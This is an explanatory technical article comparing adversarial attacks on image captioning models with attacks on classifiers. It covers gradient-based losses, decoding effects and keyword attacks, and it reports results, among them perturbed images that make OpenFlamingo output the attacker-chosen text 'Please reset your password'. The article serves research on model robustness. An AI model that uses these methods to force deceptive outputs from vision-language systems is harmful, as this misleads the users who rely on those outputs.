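# Attacking image captioning models compared with attacking classifiers: how dependence between generated words changes the problem

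## How does a captioning model write a sentence, and why was it said to be harder to fool than a classifier?

An image captioning model, or captioner, is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a sentence describing it. Search engines can use these sentences to index pictures, and screen readers can read them aloud to people who cannot see the picture. As with other neural networks that process images, changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice can make a captioner's output wrong, sometimes absurdly so. Researchers discovered this weakness in image classifiers, which output one label such as "panda", and developed their main attack methods on classifiers. When they turned to captioners, around 2017, several groups wrote that these were harder to attack. The reason later authors stress is that each word in a caption depends on the words before it.

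### Attacking a classifier

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each label it can give an image $x$. The logit for label $i$ is written $Z(x)_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier outputs the most probable label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that an attacker could change this label by altering the image in a way people cannot see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every image in it, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number.

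Finding a perturbation is much like training a network, except that the attacker adjusts the image instead of the weights. To get the label $t$, the attacker first chooses a loss, a number that shrinks as the output approaches the wanted one. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of $t$. A forward pass through the network computes the loss, and a backward pass computes its gradient with respect to the image, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel got brighter. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, trims the total change if it exceeds the allowed size, and repeats the process from the altered image.

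To limit the size of a perturbation, attackers mostly measure the largest change to any single pixel value ($L_\infty$), the perturbation's Euclidean length ($L_2$), or the number of pixels that differ ($L_0$). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledged that none of these matches human perception perfectly.

The shortest version of the procedure takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a fast way to make adversarial examples. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, so large numbers of tiny pixel changes add up. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph that a classifier labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value changes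 by 0.007, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times. For a target label $t$, the update is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{k}, t)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the size limit whenever a step has left it. One would expect such a search to get stuck at poor solutions fairly often. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked this on classifiers of small images by starting from 100,000 random points around the same picture. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

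The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed size limit. It looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that works, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls $f$ a margin loss. It falls as the target's logit rises above the highest other logit and stops falling once the gap reaches $\kappa$, after which only the size term matters. A binary search finds the smallest constant $c$ for which the attack succeeds, and a change of variables with the tanh function keeps every pixel value in its valid range. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier attackers had favoured. Later attacks on captioning models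 used the margin loss with one term for each word.

These are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole model and can compute gradients through it. A gray-box attacker knows only part of the model, and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. An attacker without access to the model can still compute a perturbation on a different one and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the original model too. An attack can also be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success.

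### How a captioner produces a sentence

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) described the captioner that became the standard target of the early attacks. Its encoder is a convolutional network (CNN) first trained as an image classifier. The captioner uses the vector of features from the classifier's last hidden layer instead of its labels. The decoder, a type of recurrent network (RNN) called an LSTM, turns these features into words one at a time. Its memory is a hidden state, a fixed-length vector that changes with every input. Gates control the change by multiplying stored values by numbers between 0 and 1, so that old information persists or fades.

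Generation starts when the image features enter the LSTM. A special start word enters next, and the network outputs a logit for every word in the vocabulary, which softmax converts into probabilities. A decoding procedure picks one word. That word becomes the next input, the hidden state changes, and a new set of probabilities comes out. The loop ends when the procedure picks a special stop word or the sentence reaches a maximum length. Producing words in this way, each conditioned on the image and on the words already in place, goes by the name of autoregressive generation, and the words already in place are the prefix. For an image $I$ and a sentence $S = (S_1, \dots, S_N)$ whose last element is the stop word, the model's probability is

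$$P(S \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(S_t \mid I, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which by itself assumes nothing about language. In a captioner, the probability of each word depends on the earlier words as well as the image. If a model instead tagged an image with $N$ unrelated labels, each factor would have the form $P(S_t \mid I)$, and an attacker could treat the model as $N$ classifiers that share an input. A perturbation can alter a captioner's tenth word directly, by changing the image features, and indirectly, by changing any of the nine words before it.

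The sentence a model produces also depends on how words are chosen from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, and it can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose that "a" has probability 0.5 as the first word and its most probable next word has probability 0.4, while for "two" these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "a" and produces a pair with probability 0.20, although the best pair starting with "two" has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the $k$ most probable partial sentences at each step and extending all of them. Vinyals and colleagues used $k = 20$. Switching to greedy decoding lowered their results by 2 points on average in BLEU, a score that measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with human ones.

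The decoding procedure affects what an attacker must do to get one particular sentence, the target caption. Greedy decoding requires the target word to rank first at every position. Beam search requires the beginning of the target caption to stay among the $k$ best partial sentences at every step, and the full caption to outscore the others at the end.

In both cases the decoder's inputs are the captioner's own earlier words, which is called free-running decoding. During training, Vinyals and colleagues instead had their model predict each word from the true preceding words of a human caption. This is called teacher forcing, a term that Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, trace to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. According to *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a paper on forecasting, teacher forcing speeds up training because early mistakes do not accumulate from step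 to step. The drawback is exposure bias. The training data never include the model's own imperfect output, so small errors in the prefix can disrupt its later predictions. Lamb and colleagues observed this effect in a network for vocal synthesis, whose hidden states after 500 steps occupied a different region under free running than under teacher forcing.

Captions are far shorter than 500 steps, so drift on that scale is unlikely. The distinction still matters to an attacker, who must choose whether to compute the gradient by feeding the decoder the words of the target caption or the words it would produce by itself.

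Captioners also differ in how often the image enters the decoder. In Show-and-Tell it enters once, before the first word, so the hidden state must carry any image information that later words depend on. Vinyals and colleagues tried supplying the image at every step and got worse results, because the network could exploit noise in the image and overfitted more easily. Show-Attend-and-Tell (2015) does supply the image at each step. Its encoder keeps separate features for different regions of the image, and an attention mechanism computes a new weighted mix of them for every word. A changed pixel can therefore affect any word directly, not only through the hidden state.

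### The claim that captioners are harder to fool

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, perturbed a photograph of a stop sign until Show-and-Tell captioned it "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." They named their method Show-and-Fool and said that crafting adversarial examples is "strictly harder" in captioning than in classification. Vinyals and colleagues had used the same phrase in 2014 to compare captioning itself with recognising the object in an image. Chen and colleagues gave two reasons, neither of which concerns the dependence between words. Treating each caption as a class would produce an enormous number of classes, many of them nearly synonymous, and researchers had studied attacks on RNNs much less than attacks on CNNs. Later in the paper they called attacks on captioners "inherently more challenging", again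 because of the number of possible captions.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) made that argument two years later in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*. They divided target models into those with independent outputs and those with structured outputs. For independent outputs, the loss splits into separate pieces and its gradient is easy to compute. For structured outputs, such as a sentence whose words depend on each other, they wrote that the gradient of the loss "may be difficult" to derive. They attributed the difficulty to this dependence rather than to the number of outputs, and counted semantic segmentation among the easy cases even though it labels every pixel of an image and so produces far more outputs than a caption has words.

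In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) made the claim without the hedge. They wrote that the temporal relationship among the words makes the adversarial gradients "much more challenging" to compute for the framework as a whole. They also cited the overwhelming number of possible captions and what they called the "multi-model" problem of a CNN joined to an RNN. These difficulties helped motivate their attack, which targets only the encoder.

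In the same year, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a broad survey of the field, that the "temporal dependency in captions" makes a captioner harder to attack than a visual model alone. The remark introduces a short list of successful attacks, and the survey gives no derivation or experiment to support it. Three of the survey's four authors, Akhtar, Mian and Shah, had also written the paper with Aafaq, so the survey is better evidence of the claim's spread than of a check by a second group.

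### Four things the claim can mean

These passages combine four claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false. For example, a model might have a vast range of possible outputs even though one backward pass is enough to compute its gradient. An exact gradient might also give the attacker almost no control over the tenth word of the caption.

The simplest argument that captioning models are harder to fool is that they have far more possible outputs. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, the usual benchmark, distinguish 1,000 labels, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ different ten-word sequences. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a targeted attack on a classifier usually gets harder as the number of labels grows. If each caption counts as a label, the number of labels is almost infinite, and a target caption would occupy nearly zero volume in the space that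 the attacker searches. They also noted that the number of possible captions is limited because a captioning model can produce only the kinds of sentence found in its training data. For example, a model trained only on captions in the active voice will not produce a passive one.

Xu and colleagues were concerned with whether the attacker can compute the gradient at all. One possible obstacle is that the decoder takes its own words as inputs. The word probabilities vary smoothly with the pixels, but the chosen word changes abruptly. As a pixel brightens, the most probable word may stay "dog" for a while and then switch to "cat". The derivative of that choice is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switch, so backpropagation through it gives no useful gradient. A classifier also makes such a choice, but only at the very end, and the attacker works with the logits that come before it.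 A captioner in free-running mode has to choose each word before it can compute the probabilities of the next. Xu and colleagues' own attack has a further complication. It prescribes only some of the words, so its loss has to sum over every way of filling in the rest.

Even when the gradient is available and exact, it may steer the late words poorly. After the prefix "a man riding a wave on top of a", the word "surfboard" is probable almost regardless of the picture, so an attacker who wants a different last word has to overcome what the decoder has learned about English. In Show-and-Tell, the pixels' influence on that word must also pass through the LSTM's gates at every intervening step. This claim doesn't appear in quite this form in any of the four papers, although the survey's phrase about temporal dependency is vague enough to cover it.

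Lastly, the claim can mean that the attacker has to fool two networks at once. The perturbation goes into the CNN, which must then output features that lead the RNN to produce the target. Aafaq and colleagues presented this as a separate difficulty. Chen and colleagues' remark that attacks on RNNs had been studied less is a weaker point, because it describes the research literature of 2017 and could stop being true without any change in the models.

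## What does an attacker optimise when the output is a sentence?

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier aims either for one particular wrong label or for any label except the right one. Both goals make sense because the list of labels is short and each label normally makes a different statement about the picture. Possible captions are far more numerous, and many of them say the same thing. Chen and colleagues printed the three captions that Show-and-Tell ranked highest for their unaltered stop-sign photograph. One was "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road", and another differed only in ending with "street". A perturbation that swaps these two captions changes the model's output but not what it says about the picture.

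Counting strings therefore gives a poor idea of how many outcomes there are. Of the $10^{40}$ ten-word strings that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows, many mean the same thing, and the model will never produce most of them. Nearly all of those it won't produce are incoherent, and the rest are good English outside the range of what it learned from its training captions. Xu and colleagues tested this limit with passive sentences and attributive clauses as targets. Of three captioners, only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced the passive, and none produced the clause. They concluded that captioners cannot vary their style as people do, but they show only one example of each kind, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Chen and colleagues' copy of Show-and-Tell produced an attributive clause without being attacked, when it captioned an unaltered photograph "A cake that is sitting on a table".

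The large output space also adds less computation than one might expect. By the chain rule, the logarithm of a caption's probability is a sum with one term per position, and each term depends on a single softmax over the vocabulary. To score a target of ten words and a stop word, the attacker needs 11 sets of 10,000 logits, or 110,000 numbers. That is 110 times as many as an ImageNet classifier outputs, even though there are $10^{37}$ times as many possible ten-word captions as ImageNet classes. Counting outputs cannot determine whether some image close to the original produces the right word at all 11 positions at once.

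### Raising the probability of one caption

Chen and colleagues kept the Carlini-Wagner set-up, with its size penalty, its tanh change of variables and its search for the constant $c$. They replaced the classifier's loss. Their simplest replacement is the negative log-probability of the target caption $S = (S_1, \dots, S_N)$, whose last element is the stop word:

$$L_{\text{log}} = -\log P(S \mid I+\delta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(S_t \mid I+\delta, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

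To evaluate this loss, the attacker runs the decoder under teacher forcing, with the target caption's words as inputs, and records the probability of the next target word at each position. Each term of the loss is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier whose labels are words. All the terms depend on the same image, so a pixel change that makes one target word more probable may make another less probable.

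The logarithm concentrates the attack's effort on target words that are still improbable. If a target word has probability $p$, the loss falls at the rate $1-p$ as that word's logit rises. This rate is 0.99 for a word with probability 0.01, but only 0.01 for a word with probability 0.99.

Attackers still use this loss. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, minimised it to make OpenFlamingo, which joins an image encoder to a large language model, output captions chosen by the attacker. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, applied it to Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model. For both models, the probabilities also depend on a text prompt, and the sum is over tokens, the words and word fragments that such models output. Zhang and colleagues also divide the sum by the number of tokens, but the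 formula has otherwise not changed since 2017.

### The margin loss and a constant that is not constant

For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used a different loss. Write $z_t(k)$ for the logit of word $k$ at position $t$, given the target's words before it. Softmax makes the log-probability of the target word

$$\log P(S_t \mid I+\delta, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}) = z_t(S_t) - \log \sum_{k} \exp z_t(k)$$

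The subtracted term is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Chen and colleagues wrote it as "constant" and concluded that the most probable caption is the one with the largest sum of logits. Xu and colleagues pointed out that the normaliser depends on the perturbation, because changing the image changes the logits of all the words, not only that of the target word. A perturbation that raised every logit by 1 would add $N$ to the sum of the target's logits but leave every probability unchanged.

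A word's probability can fall even when its logit rises. In a vocabulary of two words whose logits are both 2, each word has a probability of 0.50. If the target word's logit rises to 3 and the other word's rises to 5, the target's probability drops to 0.12.

The slip does no harm to the loss that Chen and colleagues went on to use. That loss compares logits at the same position, and the normaliser cancels in the difference:

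$$L_{\text{margin}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \max\left(-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t(k) - z_t(S_t)\right)$$

This is the Carlini-Wagner margin loss with one term per word. Chen and colleagues set the required margin $\kappa$ to 1, which makes a target word about 2.7 times as probable as the most probable other word. A position that has reached this margin contributes nothing to the gradient, so the attack works only on the positions that have not. Xu and colleagues later re-ran both versions and found that maximising the bare logits succeeded less often than using the margin loss.

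### Does winning every position produce the caption?

The margin loss treats each position separately and assumes that the preceding words are the target's. When the captioner generates a caption, the preceding words are its own previous outputs. Under greedy decoding this difference does not affect the outcome, which can be proved by a short induction.

Suppose that for some perturbed image, every target word, including the stop word, has a strictly higher logit at its position than any other word under teacher forcing, where the decoder's inputs are the target's earlier words. Greedy decoding then produces exactly the target caption. The logits depend only on the image and the words so far. At the first position, these are the image and the start word, as under teacher forcing, so greedy decoding picks the target's first word. Once it has picked the first $t-1$ target words, its inputs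 still match those under teacher forcing, so the logits also match and it picks $S_t$, continuing until the stop word ends the caption.

Conversely, if greedy decoding outputs the target, each target word must have ranked first given the words before it. Forcing a caption under greedy decoding therefore amounts to $N$ targeted attacks on classifiers with a single perturbation. Dependence between the words adds no further condition for success, although it may make some of those $N$ attacks hard.

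The attack must succeed at all $N$ positions, and a low total loss does not guarantee that. Losses of $-1$ at ten positions and $+0.5$ at one add up to $-9.5$, yet the caption is wrong. At the position with the positive loss, greedy decoding picks a word other than the target. Every later word then depends on a prefix for which the attacker never computed logits.

The proof also requires the stop word to rank first, but the margin loss as Chen and colleagues printed it sums only up to the last real word. Their log-probability loss does include the stop word. (They count the start word as $S_1$, so their indices are higher by one.) An attacker could minimise the printed margin loss completely and still get a caption that continues after "on top of a bed" with "in a room".

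This probably made little difference to the experiments. The full stop seems to be a word in Show-and-Tell's vocabulary, since some of the printed lists of top captions contain the same sentence with and without it. Training captions rarely continue after a full stop, so once the attacker has forced one, the stop word should rank first anyway. The limit of the sum may also be a misprint.

Beam search is a more serious problem, because it can fail to output a target whose words all rank first. Suppose a two-word target begins with "cat", which has probability 0.50, while "dog" has 0.45. The target's second word is the most probable word after "cat", at 0.4, while the most probable word after "dog" has 0.9. Greedy decoding outputs the target, whose total probability is 0.20. A beam search that keeps two partial sentences outputs the caption starting with "dog", whose total is 0.405.

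Xu and colleagues objected to the margin loss on related grounds. It scores every rival word after the target's prefix rather than after the rival's own prefix. In the example, the loss compares "cat" with "dog", and then compares the target's second word with other words that could follow "cat". The word that follows "dog" determines the outcome of the beam search, but the loss doesn't include it. The objection doesn't apply to greedy decoding, which never visits that prefix.

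Requiring a margin at each position helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the target caption is the most probable one. Suppose the target's two words have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, and every other word at each position trails by the full logit margin of 1. A rival first word can then have a probability of 0.22. If its best continuation has a probability of 0.95, the rival caption has a probability of 0.209, compared with 0.18 for the target.

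A log-probability loss below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, guarantees that both greedy decoding and a beam search that ranks sentences by their probability will output the target caption. At such a loss, the caption has a probability above one half. That probability is the product of each word's probability given the words before it, so each of these must also exceed one half. Every target word therefore ranks first, and greedy decoding selects it. All other captions together have a probability below one half, so the beam search cannot rank any of them above the target. The condition is sufficient but strict, since for ten words and a stop word it requires a geometric mean of about 0.94 per position.

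Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's caption for the perturbed image matched the target exactly; they didn't rely on a guarantee of either kind. Beam width is a setting in their released code.

### Asking only for keywords

An attacker may care about what the caption mentions and not about its wording. For this case Chen and colleagues chose keywords $K_1, \dots, K_M$ and minimised

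$$L_{\text{key}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \; \min_{t} \; \max\left(-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq K_j} z_t(k) - z_t(K_j)\right)$$

The innermost term is the same margin as before, now for keyword $K_j$ at position $t$. The minimum over positions picks the one where the keyword is closest to having the highest score, and only that position contributes to the gradient. The sum over $j$ means that every keyword has to appear somewhere in the caption. Chen and colleagues had no target sentence to feed to the decoder, so they fed it the model's current caption, which they updated by re-decoding at intervals.

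When there are several keywords, two of them can compete for the same position. Chen and colleagues called this "keyword collision" and gave the example of "dog" and "cat" as the two most probable second words. If their logits are 9.0 and 8.8, the term for "dog" is $-0.2$ and the term for "cat" is $+0.2$. The terms sum to zero however the attacker changes the two logits, as long as the gap stays below $\kappa$ and the two words stay the top two. The gradient is therefore zero and the attack stalls, even though only one of the words can occupy the position.

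Their remedy is a gate that replaces the margin of $K_j$ at position $t$ with a very large number if another keyword already ranks first there. If "dog" is the second word, for example, that position no longer counts for "cat". The minimum moves to the best of the remaining positions, and the attacker starts raising the logit of "cat" there. With "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" as keywords, the attack made the model caption a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

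### How often Show-and-Fool succeeded

Chen and colleagues attacked a publicly released Show-and-Tell model with an Inception-v3 encoder. They drew 1,000 images at random from the validation set of MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For each image they searched over values of $c$, running up to 1,000 steps of the Adam optimiser. It took about 38 seconds to run 1,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues always chose target captions that the model had produced for other validation images, so the attacker never asked for a sentence the model could not produce. They compared this to excluding images that a classifier already misclassifies. They also took keywords from such captions, using only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

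| Target | Margin loss: success | Margin loss: mean $L_2$ size | Log-probability loss: success | Log-probability loss: mean $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |

The sizes are averages over the successful attacks, for pixel values between $-1$ and 1. Inception-v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. A perturbation of size 2.213, spread evenly over such an image, would change each value by about half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

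These results are evidence against the idea that a near-infinite number of possible captions makes any one of them nearly unreachable. They don't show that every caption is reachable, because all the targets were sentences the model already produces for ordinary photographs. Schlarmann and Hein dropped that restriction when they attacked OpenFlamingo, whose language model can write far more than captions. With no example images in the prompt and no pixel value changed by more than 1/255 of its range, they made it output "Please reset your password", which describes no photograph, in 52% of attempts. With a limit of 4/255, they succeeded every time. For a longer target, about side effects after vaccination, they succeeded in 4% of attempts at the smaller limit and 84% at the larger. Their test was more lenient because the output only had to contain the target and could continue after it.

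With either loss, three keywords took a larger perturbation than a complete caption, even though the model was free to write any sentence around them. The smallest perturbation that produces the keywords cannot be larger than the smallest one that produces the caption they came from, because any perturbation that produces the caption also produces the keywords. The extra size must therefore come from the search, which has no fixed sentence to work towards and has to determine the keywords' positions as it runs.

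The two losses succeeded about equally often, and the log-probability loss needed smaller perturbations in all four cases. Carlini and Wagner had found the reverse for classifiers, where the margin loss did better than cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommended the margin loss for general use. They argued that the derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit, $p(1-p)$, vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, and that some defences push probabilities to those extremes.

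That derivative is correct for $p$, but the loss contains $\log p$, whose derivative with respect to the target word's logit is $1-p$. This stays close to 1 while the target word is improbable, so in theory the gradient does not vanish. Rounding errors can still make it vanish if the software computes the softmax first and then takes the logarithm.

### Pushing the original caption down

The obvious untargeted attack minimises the log-probability of the caption that the model gives the unaltered image. The same method works against a classifier because any probability taken from the correct label, such as "panda", goes to wrong labels. Probability taken from a caption, however, can go to paraphrases and nonsense as well as to false descriptions.

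A caption's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditioned on the image and the preceding words, so one improbable word can make the whole caption improbable. A targeted attacker needs the right word at every position, whereas an untargeted attacker can make the original caption improbable by changing a single word, such as "road" to "street".

The weighting by $1-p$ makes this worse. In a targeted attack, it directs effort to the target words that still have low probability, but in an untargeted attack it gives the most weight to words that have already become improbable and the least to those with the highest probability. Since the log-probability has no lower limit, the optimiser can keep suppressing a word long after it has disappeared from the caption.

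Xu and colleagues showed two results of an untargeted attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell, and both captions were ungrammatical. They explained that each meaningful caption is surrounded by many meaningless ones, so moving the output away from the original caption is likely to produce a meaningless one. They therefore argued that it "makes no sense" to count how many captions an untargeted attack has fooled. They also inferred that captioners have not learned grammar very well. Two captions are weak evidence for that, especially since the attacker had optimised the images to disrupt the model's predictions.

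Other attackers got fluent sentences from the same kind of objective. Chen and colleagues' three printed examples of untargeted attacks on Show-and-Tell are all fluent and wrong. The model captioned a pizza "A couple of umbrellas that are sitting in the grass" and described a baseball game as two elephants on a dirt road. Schlarmann and Hein obtained mostly fluent false captions from OpenFlamingo with a perturbation limit of 1/255, such as a girl surfing in the sand for a picture of giraffes. At 4/255 some outputs were incoherent, and one was just "spider web" repeated over and over. How often an untargeted attack produces nonsense evidently depends on the model and the perturbation size.

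Even when the sentences are fluent, it is unclear what should count as success. Chen and colleagues dropped their search for the best $c$ in untargeted attacks because they had no reference caption to check the result against. According to the instructions for their released code, the program treats every untargeted attempt as a failure. Instead of a success rate, they reported how similar the new caption was to the model's five top-ranked captions for the original image. The longest-phrase version of the BLEU score was 0.757 with $c = 0.01$ and 0.100 with $c = 1$.

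Schlarmann and Hein measured similarity too, using CIDEr, which counts the phrases a caption shares with human ones and gives rare phrases more weight. OpenFlamingo scored 84.0 on unaltered MSCOCO images, 9.6 after an untargeted attack limited to 1/255, and 1.7 at 4/255. As a baseline, human captions shuffled among the images scored 3.0 on average. The shuffled captions are good sentences about the wrong images, so a lower score means the output no longer resembles MSCOCO captions, even those for other images.

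Even lowering the similarity to human captions takes more than one run of the attack. MSCOCO has five human captions per image, and a perturbation that makes one improbable may not affect the others, whereas the corresponding attack on a classifier has only one label to make less likely. *Robust CLIP* (2024), a study of how to defend vision-language models, ran 100 steps against each of the five captions in turn and stopped attacking an image once its CIDEr score was below 10. It then made a more precise final attempt on the remaining images, against whichever caption had lowered the score most.

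Untargeted attacks get results sooner. On 100 MSCOCO images with perturbations limited to 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack reduced the CIDEr score to 19 after 100 steps, while their targeted attack had succeeded on only 12% of the images by then. The targeted attack reached 83% after 5,000 steps. An average score and an all-or-nothing success rate can't be compared directly, but the gap is consistent with an untargeted attack needing to spoil only one word while a targeted attack has to get every word right.

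### A forced sentence and a changed description

*One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025), a benchmark, counts an attack on a caption as successful if the caption names the target category and does not name the source category, that of the object actually in the picture. Chen and colleagues' keyword attack is similar, but its loss has no term for the original object, so a caption that mentioned both the cake and the dog would have satisfied it if the other keywords appeared too.

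The target-caption loss has no such term either, and Zhang and colleagues measured the consequences. They perturbed an image so that Qwen3-VL named a target object in reply to one prompt, then asked the model other questions about the same image. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the target, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there. They classed answers that were not valid language separately, as "degeneration", so that these would not count as successes.

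The forced-sentence attack achieved complete replacement in about 24% of image pairs at a limit of 4/255, and raising the limit to 16/255 did not increase that rate. An attack that instead matched the image's features to those of a picture of the target reached 38% and 72% at the same limits. The model often produced the forced answer to the prompt that Zhang and colleagues had optimised, but when they asked about the original object, its output usually still indicated that the object was present.

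## When can the gradient be computed exactly, and when do the model's own words get in the way?

When the attacker has a complete target caption, computing a captioner's adversarial gradients doesn't pose the difficulty that Aafaq and colleagues saw. Their paper describes the calculation, which backpropagates the error from the LSTM to the CNN's input for every time step. Standard software handles all the time steps in a single backward pass.

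### A complete target caption

Write $E$ for the encoder, $F$ for one step of the decoder and $h_t$ for the hidden state. With the target caption $S_1, \dots, S_N$ and the start word $S_0$, teacher forcing computes

$$h_0 = E(x), \qquad h_t = F(h_{t-1}, S_{t-1}), \qquad z_t = W h_t$$

where the matrix $W$ turns the hidden state into logits. The attacker fixed the words $S_0, \dots, S_{N-1}$ before the attack began, so they are constants. No pixel affects them, and no step of the calculation involves choosing a word. Copying $F$ once for each position, which is called unrolling the decoder, gives an ordinary deep network with one image as its input and $N$ sets of logits as its output.

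The backward pass starts at the last word. If $L_t$ is the loss at position $t$, the gradient with respect to each hidden state is

$$G_t = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t} + \left(\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)^{\!\top} G_{t+1}$$

with $G_{N+1} = 0$ and no loss term at $t = 0$. Each position adds its own contribution to a running total, which passes once through every decoder step and then once through the encoder. A caption of ten words and a stop word takes 11 decoder steps, so the cost grows in proportion to the caption's length. With attention, the image features also enter $F$ directly at every position. That gives the gradient more routes back to the image but does not make it any less exact.

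A gradient is "exact" here if it is the true derivative of the loss, apart from rounding. It may still be a poor guide for the attack, for instance because the contributions of late words shrink as they pass back through the chain.

An untargeted attack that lowers the probability of the model's original caption also has an exact gradient, because that caption is a fixed prefix too. But once the perturbation has changed the model's first word, the loss can stop reflecting the model's output, because its later terms are still conditioned on the original opening.

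### A captioner with two-word captions

The difficulty appears when the loss depends on words that the model chooses during the attack. An invented captioner is enough to show it. Its image is a single number $x$, its captions have two words, and $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function:

$$P(\text{cat}) = s(x), \qquad P(\text{sleeps} \mid \text{cat}) = s(x-1), \qquad P(\text{sleeps} \mid \text{dog}) = s(-1-x)$$

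The first word is either "cat" or "dog", and the second is either "sleeps" or "runs". At each position, greedy decoding picks the word with probability above one half.

| Image $x$ | Greedy caption |
|---|---|
| below −1 | dog sleeps |
| −1 to 0 | dog runs |
| 0 to 1 | cat runs |
| above 1 | cat sleeps |

Suppose that the unaltered image is $x = -0.5$, which the model captions "dog runs", and that the attacker wants "sleeps" as the second word. The gradient of $\log P(\text{sleeps})$ is −0.62 if the first word is "dog" and +0.82 if it is "cat". Both signs are correct because the model can produce "sleeps" at either end of the scale. In free-running decoding, the model picks the first word by an argmax, whose derivative is zero wherever it exists. Backpropagation therefore treats "dog" as a constant and returns −0.62, which doesn't show that the slope reverses once $x$ passes 0.

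The loss, $-\log P(\text{sleeps})$ given the model's own first word, has a sharp peak of 1.31 at $x = 0$. The two branches meet there only because the example is symmetrical. If $P(\text{sleeps} \mid \text{dog})$ were $s(-2-x)$ instead, the loss would drop abruptly from 2.13 to 1.31 as the first word changed from "dog" to "cat". Gradient descent starting from $x < 0$ would never reach this drop, because each step would move $x$ further below 0.

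An attacker who wants the complete caption "cat sleeps" does not have this problem. Under teacher forcing, the gradient of the caption's log-probability is $0.62 + 0.82 = 1.44$, and is positive for every $x$. Following the gradient changes the model's caption from "dog runs" to "cat runs" and then to "cat sleeps". Even as the attack progresses, the probability of "sleeps" after "dog", the word the model actually writes, falls from 0.38 to 0.27 as $x$ rises from −0.5 to 0.

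### Decoding again every five steps

Show-and-Fool's keyword attack uses the model's current caption as its prefix. Chen and colleagues started with the caption of the unaltered image and held it fixed for five optimisation steps. They then generated captions for the perturbed image, used the top-ranked one as the new prefix, and repeated the cycle. Within each cycle the gradient is exact for that prefix, but it doesn't account for how changing the image would change the prefix itself.

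The small captioner shows how such a search can stall. Let the keywords be "cat" and "sleeps", with $x = -0.5$ and "dog runs" as the current caption. In the log-probability version of the loss, the term that makes "cat" more probable as the first word pushes $x$ up with a strength of 0.62. The term that makes "sleeps" more probable after "dog" pushes $x$ down equally strongly, so the gradient is exactly zero. From any nearby starting point below 0, small steps lead back to $-0.5$, and decoding returns "dog runs" every time. Yet any image with $x$ above 1 would give a caption with both keywords.

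The margin loss does no better. Its two terms, $-x$ and $1+x$, sum to 1 for every $x$ between −2 and 0, so the gradient is zero across that interval. The attack stalls because it pushes the model to put "sleeps" after "dog" and also to remove "dog". This differs from the keyword collision in the previous section because the two words belong in different positions.

A search can also enter a loop if the gradient pushes the image towards the point where a word changes, and pushes it back once the word has changed. Each new decoding then undoes the effect of the previous one.

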